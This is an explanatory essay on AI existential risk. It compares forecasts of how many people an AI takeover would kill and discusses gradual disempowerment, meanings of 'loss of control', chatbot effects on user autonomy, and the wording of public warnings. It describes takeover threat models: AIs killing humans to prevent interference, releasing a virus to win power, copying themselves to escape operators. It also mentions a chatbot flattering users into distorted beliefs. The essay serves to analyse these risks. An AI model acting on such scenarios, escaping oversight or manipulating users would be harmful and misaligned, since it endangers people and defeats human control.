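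In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board, expected that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He was less certain about deaths, saying that "most people could die" if this happened, and he did not say that everyone could. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, nevertheless groups Christiano's remarks about "irreversible loss of control" with Hubinger's.

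Such statements are easier to compare once the estimate is split in two:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

Imagine two researchers who both put the chance of an AI takeover at 20%. One thinks a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, so her probability of extinction is 5%. The other thinks that chance is 95%, so his is 19%. If both think any survivors would be permanently disempowered, both would answer 20% to the AI Impacts question, even though his probability of extinction is nearly four times hers.

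The calculation also works backwards. Anyone who puts extinction within a decade at 10%, and expects it to come only through takeover, must put takeover at 40% if they share her view of what follows, but at only about 10.5% if they share his. (People could also die out without a takeover, for instance if someone used AI to design a plague. A full estimate would add the chance of that.)

### Why takeover might mean death

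Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI believe the second factor is close to 100%. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current training methods would give a superintelligence aims that nobody chose and that leave no room for human welfare.

An AI that took power would seek resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an old remark of Yudkowsky's that the AI neither hates nor loves you, and "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". Human bodies are a tiny part of the matter on Earth, so the more serious threat is to the things people live on, such as farmland, water and sunlight. The paper also quotes Bostrom, who makes both this point and the one about atoms.

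Individual people might be no match for a superintelligence, but people who had built one could build another with different aims, and the second would be a serious competitor to the first. Humans also have nuclear weapons. An AI that took power would therefore have a reason to make sure that humans could never interfere again, and killing them is one way to do it.

People could also die as a side effect of industrial growth. If machines build factories and power stations that build more of the same, output can keep doubling until it reaches a physical limit, such as how fast Earth can shed waste heat. The oceans could boil before growth stopped. This could happen even if the AI didn't fear anyone. The argument that an AI would kill people because they are potential rivals is weaker for a very powerful AI, which might be able to disarm them and confiscate their computers instead.

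### A small reason to spare people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agrees that AIs with effectively all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. But he thinks they would probably have some reason to spare them, and that a very small one might be enough.

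His argument depends on cost. An AI could carry on building until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that plans to use the resources of many galaxies, he puts the cost at well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. (Keeping the Earth itself habitable would cost more, though he thinks still under a billionth, so people might survive in shelters while the oceans boiled.)

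The AI might make this sacrifice because it cared slightly about people, or because someone else rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests the reward could come from aliens it might meet one day, or through "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict what the other will do. He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people at perhaps 85%, and the chance that such a motive would fail to save them at about 20%. It could fail because the AI might be impatient, might be racing other AIs or might never get round to saving people. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

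He then estimates how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. He thinks industrial expansion has about a 15% chance of doing so. The possibility that an AI actively wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, adds about 4 percentage points. The takeover itself adds about 5, since an AI might release a virus to improve its chances of winning or keeping power. Altogether he puts extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die, so expected deaths come to about half of everyone alive.

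Both totals assume that a takeover has already happened. One reader asked him to repeat this in the conclusion for people skimming the post, and he agreed. In the copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the site of his employer, Redwood Research, the sentence still reads "We have a ~25% chance of extinction", without the condition. He also defines death more broadly than usual, to include altering people without their consent so thoroughly that they become very different, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. His figures therefore count as deaths some outcomes that other people would call captivity.

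### Objections to the small motive

Many readers disputed the inference that an AI that cared slightly about humans would devote a small share of its resources to them. One gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. She spends her whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI that would like humans to survive, other things being equal, might still prefer an extra galaxy of whatever it likes most, and a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2024, noting that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but that a billionaire won't give a stranger $77 merely because it is an equally small share of his fortune.

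Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a tiny share of its resources, however many it has. He suggested that most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. His critics answered that this is true of humans but might not be true of a machine with a different history. Greenblatt thought a weak preference of this kind was reasonably likely to arise even if developers made no serious effort beyond what was commercially profitable.

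Other readers accepted that an AI might have weak motives of this kind but doubted that these would favour people as they are. They suggested that it might want to fill the Earth with some other form of intelligent life, or to keep humans as frozen or digital copies. Someone who paid it to preserve humanity might want "a pretty nice zoo". Greenblatt thought that keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources than scanning them, and that anyone who cared enough to save them would probably care about their wishes too.

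One commenter on Redwood Research's site put the chance that the AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that it would have some motive to spare them. The commenter attributed most of the lower figure to future trade with aliens and only about 1% to kindness that came from training. The commenter argued that a great deal of an AI's training would have to go right for it to care about humans in the right way, and that such an AI probably wouldn't have taken over. If the chance is 15% rather than 85%, a takeover would usually end in extinction, because industrial expansion would kill everyone.

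Whether an AI would kill people also depends on how powerful it is when it takes over. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, so it would have more reason to kill people first. One reader remarked that survival is most plausible if a single AI becomes overwhelmingly strong very quickly, which Greenblatt considers relatively unlikely. Greenblatt replied that an AI could instead gain control gradually, and that mass killing along the way might only provoke a stronger response.

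Greenblatt's own estimates changed during the discussion. In one comment he gave a roughly 50% chance that an AI would be slightly kind, and in another he gave 35% for an AI that cared enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to about 35%. He had called the post "pretty low-effort notes" from the start, and nobody has evidence about how such an AI would weigh a slight wish to be kind against the small amount of resources required. The figures are best read as showing how natural the idea of a slightly kind AI seems to each person.

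Greenblatt doubts that the answer should change what people do, because humans would lose control of their future even if they all survived. This is reasonable if the long-run future matters most. But the answer matters to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because about four billion more of them would die if an AI killed nearly everyone rather than half.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

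John Clark Levin, who writes about AI forecasting, objected in 2026 that Greenblatt's estimate gives too much probability to takeovers that kill many people but not all. Levin expects a takeover to kill either few people or almost everyone.

Levin thinks that people would notice if the oceans began to boil, and would fight. They would either stop the AI or force it to remove them as a threat, so he sees few stable situations in which it kills billions and lets the rest live. He adds that societies limit damage well until their defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, but deaths can jump once the hospitals are overwhelmed. To kill about half of humanity, an AI would need just the right mixture of strength and restraint. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue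 AI would measure its losses in galaxies at all, because current systems that defy people often do so while confused or self-consciously malicious.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover every future he considers, including those with no takeover, so his 29% isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25%. If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That number follows from the others if "takeover" means only the first two outcomes, which total 37%, and if about half of people die in the second.

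| Forecast | What it assumes | Everyone or nearly everyone dies | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | About 25% (extinction only) | About 50% |
| Levin | No takeover assumed | 29% | About 33% |
| Levin | Takeover, if every takeover kills more than 1% | About 78% | About 89% |

The last row leaves out bloodless takeovers, although Levin's argument implies they are one of the two likely kinds. If ten percentage points of his 63% were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the expected share of people killed, given a takeover, would fall from 89% to about 70%. That is still well above Greenblatt's estimate of half, but part of the gap comes from what each counts as a takeover.

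### What a superintelligence would want with slaves

Neither forecast has a separate category for slavery. A master gains from slaves when he needs work that he can't get done more cheaply another way. The AI Impacts survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AI with such machines would lose by keeping human labourers, who need food, shelter and guards. A human body uses only about 100 watts, but that energy comes from food, and crops store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them. Solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so on the field that feeds a labourer they could supply machines with about 20 times as much energy as the crops store.

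The principle of comparative advantage, which economists might raise as an objection, doesn't guarantee that people's work would pay for their food. Under this principle, trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it does relatively well. People would always be relatively good at something, but farm horses were also still relatively good at some jobs after the tractor arrived, and farmers got rid of most of them.

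Human labour could be valuable for a while, however. An AI that could outthink everyone but had few robots would still need people to run power stations, mine metals and repair machines. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected it to take 17 years for a machine to be able to wire a new home. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. Butler's machines and the robots in *R.U.R.* spared people for much the same reason. In each case, people are protected only while they are needed. The AI wouldn't have to force people to work. It could pay them, perhaps through a company whose staff didn't know who was in charge.

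Greenblatt noted that human coups kill surprisingly few people and thought the same might be true of an AI coup. Several commenters on his post replied that people who seize a country usually want a population to rule, whereas an AI would have no use for one. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens, and that they also often avoid bloodshed because it doesn't help them. His answer gives some reason to expect people to survive an AI takeover, but no reason to expect the AI to put them to work.

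An AI might also want people for something other than labour, and captivity could then be worse than death. If training rewarded it for human approval, it might come to want approval for its own sake. The sceptical commenter on Redwood's site imagined such an AI running crude simulated humans who say "amazing work" around the clock. Greenblatt thinks aims of this sort, left over from training, are unlikely but possible. He also mentions that an AI might mistreat people to threaten someone who cared about them.

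Slavery in the ordinary sense is more plausible under a human ruler than under an AI. A dictator may want obedience, status or revenge, which machines might not supply, and AI could help him watch and control everyone. In the 2023 survey, 73% of the researchers asked said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Greenblatt's estimates exclude this danger because he counts a takeover only when no human group controls the AIs.

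## Losing autonomy without being conquered

People could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers, most of which would look sensible at the time.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. But companies and governments also need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want even without deliberate pressure. If AI could do the same jobs better and more cheaply, that need would disappear. Votes and strikes would also lose much of their force, since a strike hurts only an employer who can't replace the strikers.

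### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A shop stocks coffee because its customers have money, and most of them earn that money by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them much less other work to move to. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would also have less reason to train for work that machines were about to take over, which would make people more dependent on the machines.

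Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever, living on dividends or a state income, but almost all economic activity would serve purposes other than theirs. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford food because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is less familiar. They treat beliefs, customs and stories as competing to spread, much as organisms do. Until now these could spread only through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This limited the harm an idea could do, though not enough to prevent genocides. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what circulated, an idea could flourish while the people who believed it suffered. A small early example is "Sydney", a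 moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

Governments depend on their citizens to pay taxes, run the administration, and serve as police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue and do the work instead. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Surveillance systems might also detect a protest movement before it could put pressure on anyone.

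"Rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources, give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. *Position* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. It wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Many live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run, so their disempowerment is closer to relative than absolute. Norway fits the argument less well. It was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that produced them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its schools, courts and army.

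### How one loss leads to another

If the economy stopped serving people, a government that stepped in to help could gain more power over them. Suppose voters respond to mass unemployment by making the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could buy food again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. If they also asked it to protect them from manipulative media, officials would gain power over what everyone heard. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades.

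Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because their influence on one another can be harmful as easily as helpful. They think the process could leave people unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. In 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom they quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, for instance through pollution or the exhaustion of resources.

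### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one leave out politics. People who lose their jobs or status tend to organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people AI displaces may be better at organizing than the Luddites were, because many of them are skilled professionals. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would each lead to a different course from that of the United States. He thinks fear of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before anyone builds such AI.

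Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection. AI could help a government predict and suppress unrest, and a country that held back might fall behind those that didn't, so the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least say. Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt, like that of the Luddites, can strengthen the existing order. His objection still weakens the case for a smooth, universal slide into disempowerment. It also suggests that timing matters a great deal, because workers have more leverage while employers still need them.

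Another objection is that people could own the machines and live off the proceeds. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company to make AI agents legally accountable, considers the charge that such companies would speed up disempowerment. It replies that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, that economists don't yet know where, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. But ownership may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

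People with obedient AI could also ask it to warn them and suggest a way out, but knowing about the problem would not be enough to solve it. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses customers if no other firm does the same, even if it knows that everyone would be better off if all firms did. Countries face similar pressure. Governments have solved such problems before, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and giving up the benefits of AI would be a far greater sacrifice.

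Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of autonomy. They suggest limiting what AI may own or decide, taxing its revenue, and using AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They also want researchers to track measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Their case now rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and these measures would help show whether the process had begun.

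### Collapse and enfeeblement

A slow process could also end in collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. In her illustration, set in 2040, faked evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

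The economy fails in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe it may thrive without people. Emergency food stocks and backup power would help in the first scenario and hardly at all in the second. Kasirzadeh's account also gives some common ground to people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about extinction, because today's surveillance or misinformation could be an early part of a later catastrophe. But it makes the catastrophe harder to identify. She quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", and a gradual loss may have no such moment.

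Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses the word "enfeeblement" to describe how people could lose the skills to run their own affairs, and have little reason to learn new ones, as they delegate more tasks to machines. The usual illustration is the film *WALL-E* (2008), in which the passengers of a spaceship lie in floating chairs while machines do everything for them. Enfeeblement can occur without disempowerment, and vice versa. A rich landowner who can't cook or mend a fence may still be very powerful, while a skilled weaver in 1811 had lost his bargaining power but kept his skill. Better schooling might prevent enfeeblement, but it would have done little to restore the weaver's bargaining power.

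### Three meanings of "losing control"

Someone who signs a declaration demanding that humans stay in charge could be worried about any of three things.

| What happens | Who ends up in control | Example | Would better control of AI by its owners help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes its operators | Nobody, or the AI | A model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running | Yes |
| Humanity as a whole loses its say | No human group | Markets and ministries run on AI and serve purposes that nobody chose | Only partly, since each system may already obey its owner |
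| Ordinary people lose their say to those who use AI | Companies or governments | An employer's software rejects applicants, who have no way to appeal | No, and it could make matters worse |

Safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean an AI escaping its operators. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keep the first edition's definition, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They class this as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and cover risks to human autonomy in a separate chapter on systemic risks, next to effects on jobs. The boundary between loss of control and loss of autonomy is not always this clear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) credits the same series of reports with distinguishing "active" loss of control, in which AI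 works against human oversight, from "passive" loss, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or trust. Passive loss is very close to gradual disempowerment.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most definitions of loss of control concern control of the AI and neglect control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if automated trading disrupts food supplies. One group can also lose control while another keeps it, so it helps to ask who has lost control and what they have lost control of.

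When voters hear that people could lose control over AI, they may think of its use by companies and governments. In *voters are surprisingly open to talking about ai risk*, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, reported that people on the street readily accepted the phrase "could lose control over" AI. A commenter doubted that they understood it as the volunteer did. The commenter argued that most hostility to AI is about its use by large companies, governments and employers, and that this is what ordinary people mean by losing control of it. Another account in the same discussion suggests otherwise, because the main questions people asked were whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world like Skynet. These are anecdotes, and nobody had asked voters what they meant by the phrase. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026),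 a report on focus groups, avoids the ambiguity by listing "humans using AI to gain control over others" separately from AI that threatens humans by itself.

The canvasser replied that allies don't need to share a reason if they want the same thing. That seems right for measures such as safety testing, but the canvasser also expected that a complete halt to AI would split people worried about jobs from people worried about extinction, because it would now cause a recession. People could also split over security, because keeping the most powerful AI under the tight control of one company or government might reduce the chance of it escaping but would alarm anyone who feared that company or government.

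### Personal autonomy

An individual can lose autonomy even if society as a whole keeps it. The philosopher Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 safety report, divides personal autonomy into authenticity, which is whether people's beliefs and desires are really their own, and agency, which is whether they can act on them. A chatbot that flatters someone into believing a conspiracy theory damages that person's authenticity, while a bank's software that refuses a loan without explanation restricts the applicant's agency. Prunkl also points out that preferences can adapt to what is on offer. Someone who hears only the songs an app selects may come to like them best, and it's hard to say whether that is manipulation or just acquiring a taste.

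In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The team used software to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values. Loss of skill alone didn't count. A sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still use satellite navigation to go where she likes.

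The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships. Some users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some who sent its drafts later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings mostly describe potential harm because the researchers couldn't see what people did afterward.

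Users gave more favourable ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general. This is awkward for companies that train chatbots on users' approval, although some people may like to defer to someone else. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in who sent feedback. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link with gradual disempowerment. If workers who let AI make judgements for them get more done than workers who don't, competition could reward the loss of autonomy well before machines replace anyone.

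Pope Leo XIV approaches the subject through human dignity. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching published in May 2026, concerns safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. In the accompanying summary, dignity is "the criterion to orient technical progress". When he presented the encyclical, he asked people to face the challenges with courage and cooperate in building a more human society, which treats the outcome as their responsibility. In October 2026, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. An appeal to dignity doesn't depend on forecasts about superintelligence, and it can explain why someone might be wronged by a system that makes them content. It gives less guidance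 on how much people may delegate, since a patient who trusts a surgeon loses no dignity by doing so.

### Would permanent comfort be a catastrophe?

People might remain numerous and prosperous while losing all meaningful influence over civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. It adds that deciding which kinds of influence matter is a value judgement. Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia could include such a world, but only if it had little value, and whether it would is disputed.

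Most people alive today have almost no influence over the direction of civilization, and few think this ruins their lives. They care more about their families, friends, health and work. If machines ended poverty and disease, a subsistence farmer would gain a great deal and lose very little power. Control isn't always good, either. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't. Humans have used their control of the Earth to build hospitals, but also to fight wars and keep billions of animals in factory farms.

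People who are powerless individually have sometimes been powerful together, ending slavery in many countries and overthrowing dictators. If humanity lost that collective power for good, nobody could correct a mistake, including the mistake of handing over power. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fall.

Comfort would also be insecure. If there were a 1% chance each year that whatever ran the world would stop providing it, the chance of its lasting a century would be about 37%, and of its lasting five centuries less than 1%. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues similarly that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. A machine might be far more dependable than any master, and if the yearly risk were one in a million, the practical worry would nearly vanish. Pettit's objection would remain,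 but as a concern about people's standing rather than their safety.

People born into such a world might be perfectly happy with it. Their happiness would be weaker evidence than it seems that the world is good for them, because they would have grown up with preferences suited to what it offered. The same doubt also applies to people today. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

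Much of the case for calling this a catastrophe therefore depends on whether it is permanent. If a generation handed its affairs to machines and could take them back, that would be an experiment, perhaps a good one, but an irreversible handover would also decide the matter for everyone born later. Even someone who thinks that pleasant lives are all that matters has reason to want a way back, unless they are almost certain that the lives will stay pleasant.

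## How the wording of public warnings is chosen

Campaigners who warn the public about AI have made very different choices about whether to mention extinction, suffering or loss of autonomy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is itself a warning. The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later, and a coalition it helped bring together issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026.

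| Warning | Harms in the text | Extinction | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilization | Absent | Labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Extinction | The only harm | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Book title, September 2025 | Everyone's death | The only harm | None in the title, though its authors want a worldwide halt |
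| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, extinction | Last in a list, in the preamble | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Pro-Human declaration, March 2026 | Replacement of people at work and in relationships, concentrated power, harm to children, lost liberty | Absent | 33 principles, including the ban from the 2025 statement |

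Nothing in the table refers to suffering on a vast scale. The declaration comes closest, with a principle that nobody should design AI that would deserve legal personhood. Following this principle might also mean fewer artificial minds able to suffer, but the declaration lists it under human liberty.

### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organizations. The other signatories first learned of the text when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023).

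The letter presents the danger as a series of questions. The first ones are about propaganda and lost jobs, which were easy to picture in 2023, and later ones are about minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about losing control of civilization. Being replaced comes close to extinction, but the letter doesn't use that word. "Existential risk" appears only in the titles of academic works cited in the footnotes, which also cite a well-known paper on the harms of existing language models. People worried about existing harms and people worried about extinction could both find their concern in the letter. The institute said in its FAQs that present harms such as discrimination were "deeply concerning" and that it wanted everyone with a stake in AI to be able to contribute.

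The institute demanded a pause because it believed that the labs would like to stop but might feel unable to while their rivals continued. It thought a public commitment by all of them would relieve this pressure. It admitted that the laws it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped the letter would help build political will for them. The demand was less exact than it looks, because there was no agreed way to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as the measure.

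Two months after the letter calling for a pause, Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading labs had signed it, and no leading lab paused. A specific demand can also be held against people who never made it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he says he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

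### One sentence about extinction

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement. He said extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. The statement's preamble similarly describes the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks, and the hope of creating "common knowledge" that many experts share that concern.

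A widely held belief becomes common knowledge when people know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Suppose forty people in a university department privately worry that AI could kill everyone, but each expects the others to laugh. They could learn from an anonymous survey how common the worry is, but each might still wonder whether the others had seen the results. A public list of names would remove that doubt too. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

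This purpose favours a short text, since every extra clause gives somebody a reason not to sign. Hendrycks said the Center kept the statement to 22 words in order to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or about how to prevent them. He gave the same kind of reason for leaving out policy. A "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, would have diluted the message. (The preamble, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out, is more than twice as long as the statement.)

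Neither the preamble nor Hendrycks's remarks to Roose explain why the organizers wrote "extinction" and not "existential risk". The closest thing to a reason is the taboo Krueger described, which a softer phrase would have left in place. Newspaper readers also know the word "extinction", whereas even researchers disagree about what "existential risk" should cover.

The narrower word leaves permanent disempowerment out of the sentence Krueger initiated, although he takes that outcome seriously. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he thinks most about the end of humanity and considers it more likely than not on the current path. But he also described futures in which people survive on the margins of a society run by AI, which might treat them like pets or farm animals. He helped develop the argument about gradual disempowerment, and he suspects that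 the roots of the problem are more social than technical, a view the sentence also omits.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was also meant to suggest how to respond to AI risk. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb, and the release presents cooperation on nuclear risks as a model. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the statement makes, since two problems can both deserve to be global priorities without being equally dangerous.

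The comparison leaves out climate change, and readers of the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, suggested reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. Another expected attacks from both American parties, from the left for neglecting the climate and from the right for sounding like climate campaigners. These are outsiders' guesses, but they fit what Hendrycks said about uniting people who disagree.

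### An absolute title

MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, decided to be blunt more than a year before their book came out. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Its plans included "a short, powerful book for general audiences".

Politicians build coalitions by making concessions, and MIRI feared that this would make a law meant to keep humanity alive useless. It thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they came to believe that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, "including their children". The public matters to MIRI's strategy because elected politicians want to please voters.

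Advisers had told MIRI to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of opinions people consider respectable at a given time. MIRI replied that it wanted to "shatter" the window. It argued that many other organizations were already making the moderate case, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, it believed a mild message would never motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wanted.

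That last argument is persuasive for an organization that wants a worldwide shutdown, since voters would hardly accept one to avoid a modest risk. It gives a group that wants safety testing much less reason to be blunt. The argument about other organizations also holds only if they stay diplomatic. MIRI had little evidence about what worked, and admitted that it was hard to measure the effect of its articles and interviews. It expected that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term, and accepted this in order to gain a reputation for straight talk.

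The book's title suits MIRI's strategy well, though the strategy doesn't discuss it. MIRI planned a detailed online reference for the "nuance and complexity" that would not fit in a popular book, so readers would meet the plain claim first and the qualifications later. One qualification that the book's cover doesn't suggest appears in a footnote to the strategy, where MIRI writes that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems and that it wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely.

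*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is absolute only about what would happen if someone built superintelligence. If the chance that anyone builds it is 40%, and the chance that everyone then dies is 95%, the overall risk of extinction by this route is 38%. A reader who expects governments to stop the technology could accept the title and still think extinction unlikely. The "if" also implies a remedy, which is not to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz takes "dies" literally but reads the title as saying that everyone would "probably" die. That wording is more careful, but it would make a weaker title.

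### Many harms and one ban

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban. The reasons in its preamble start with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, continue with losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and end with "even potential human extinction". The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

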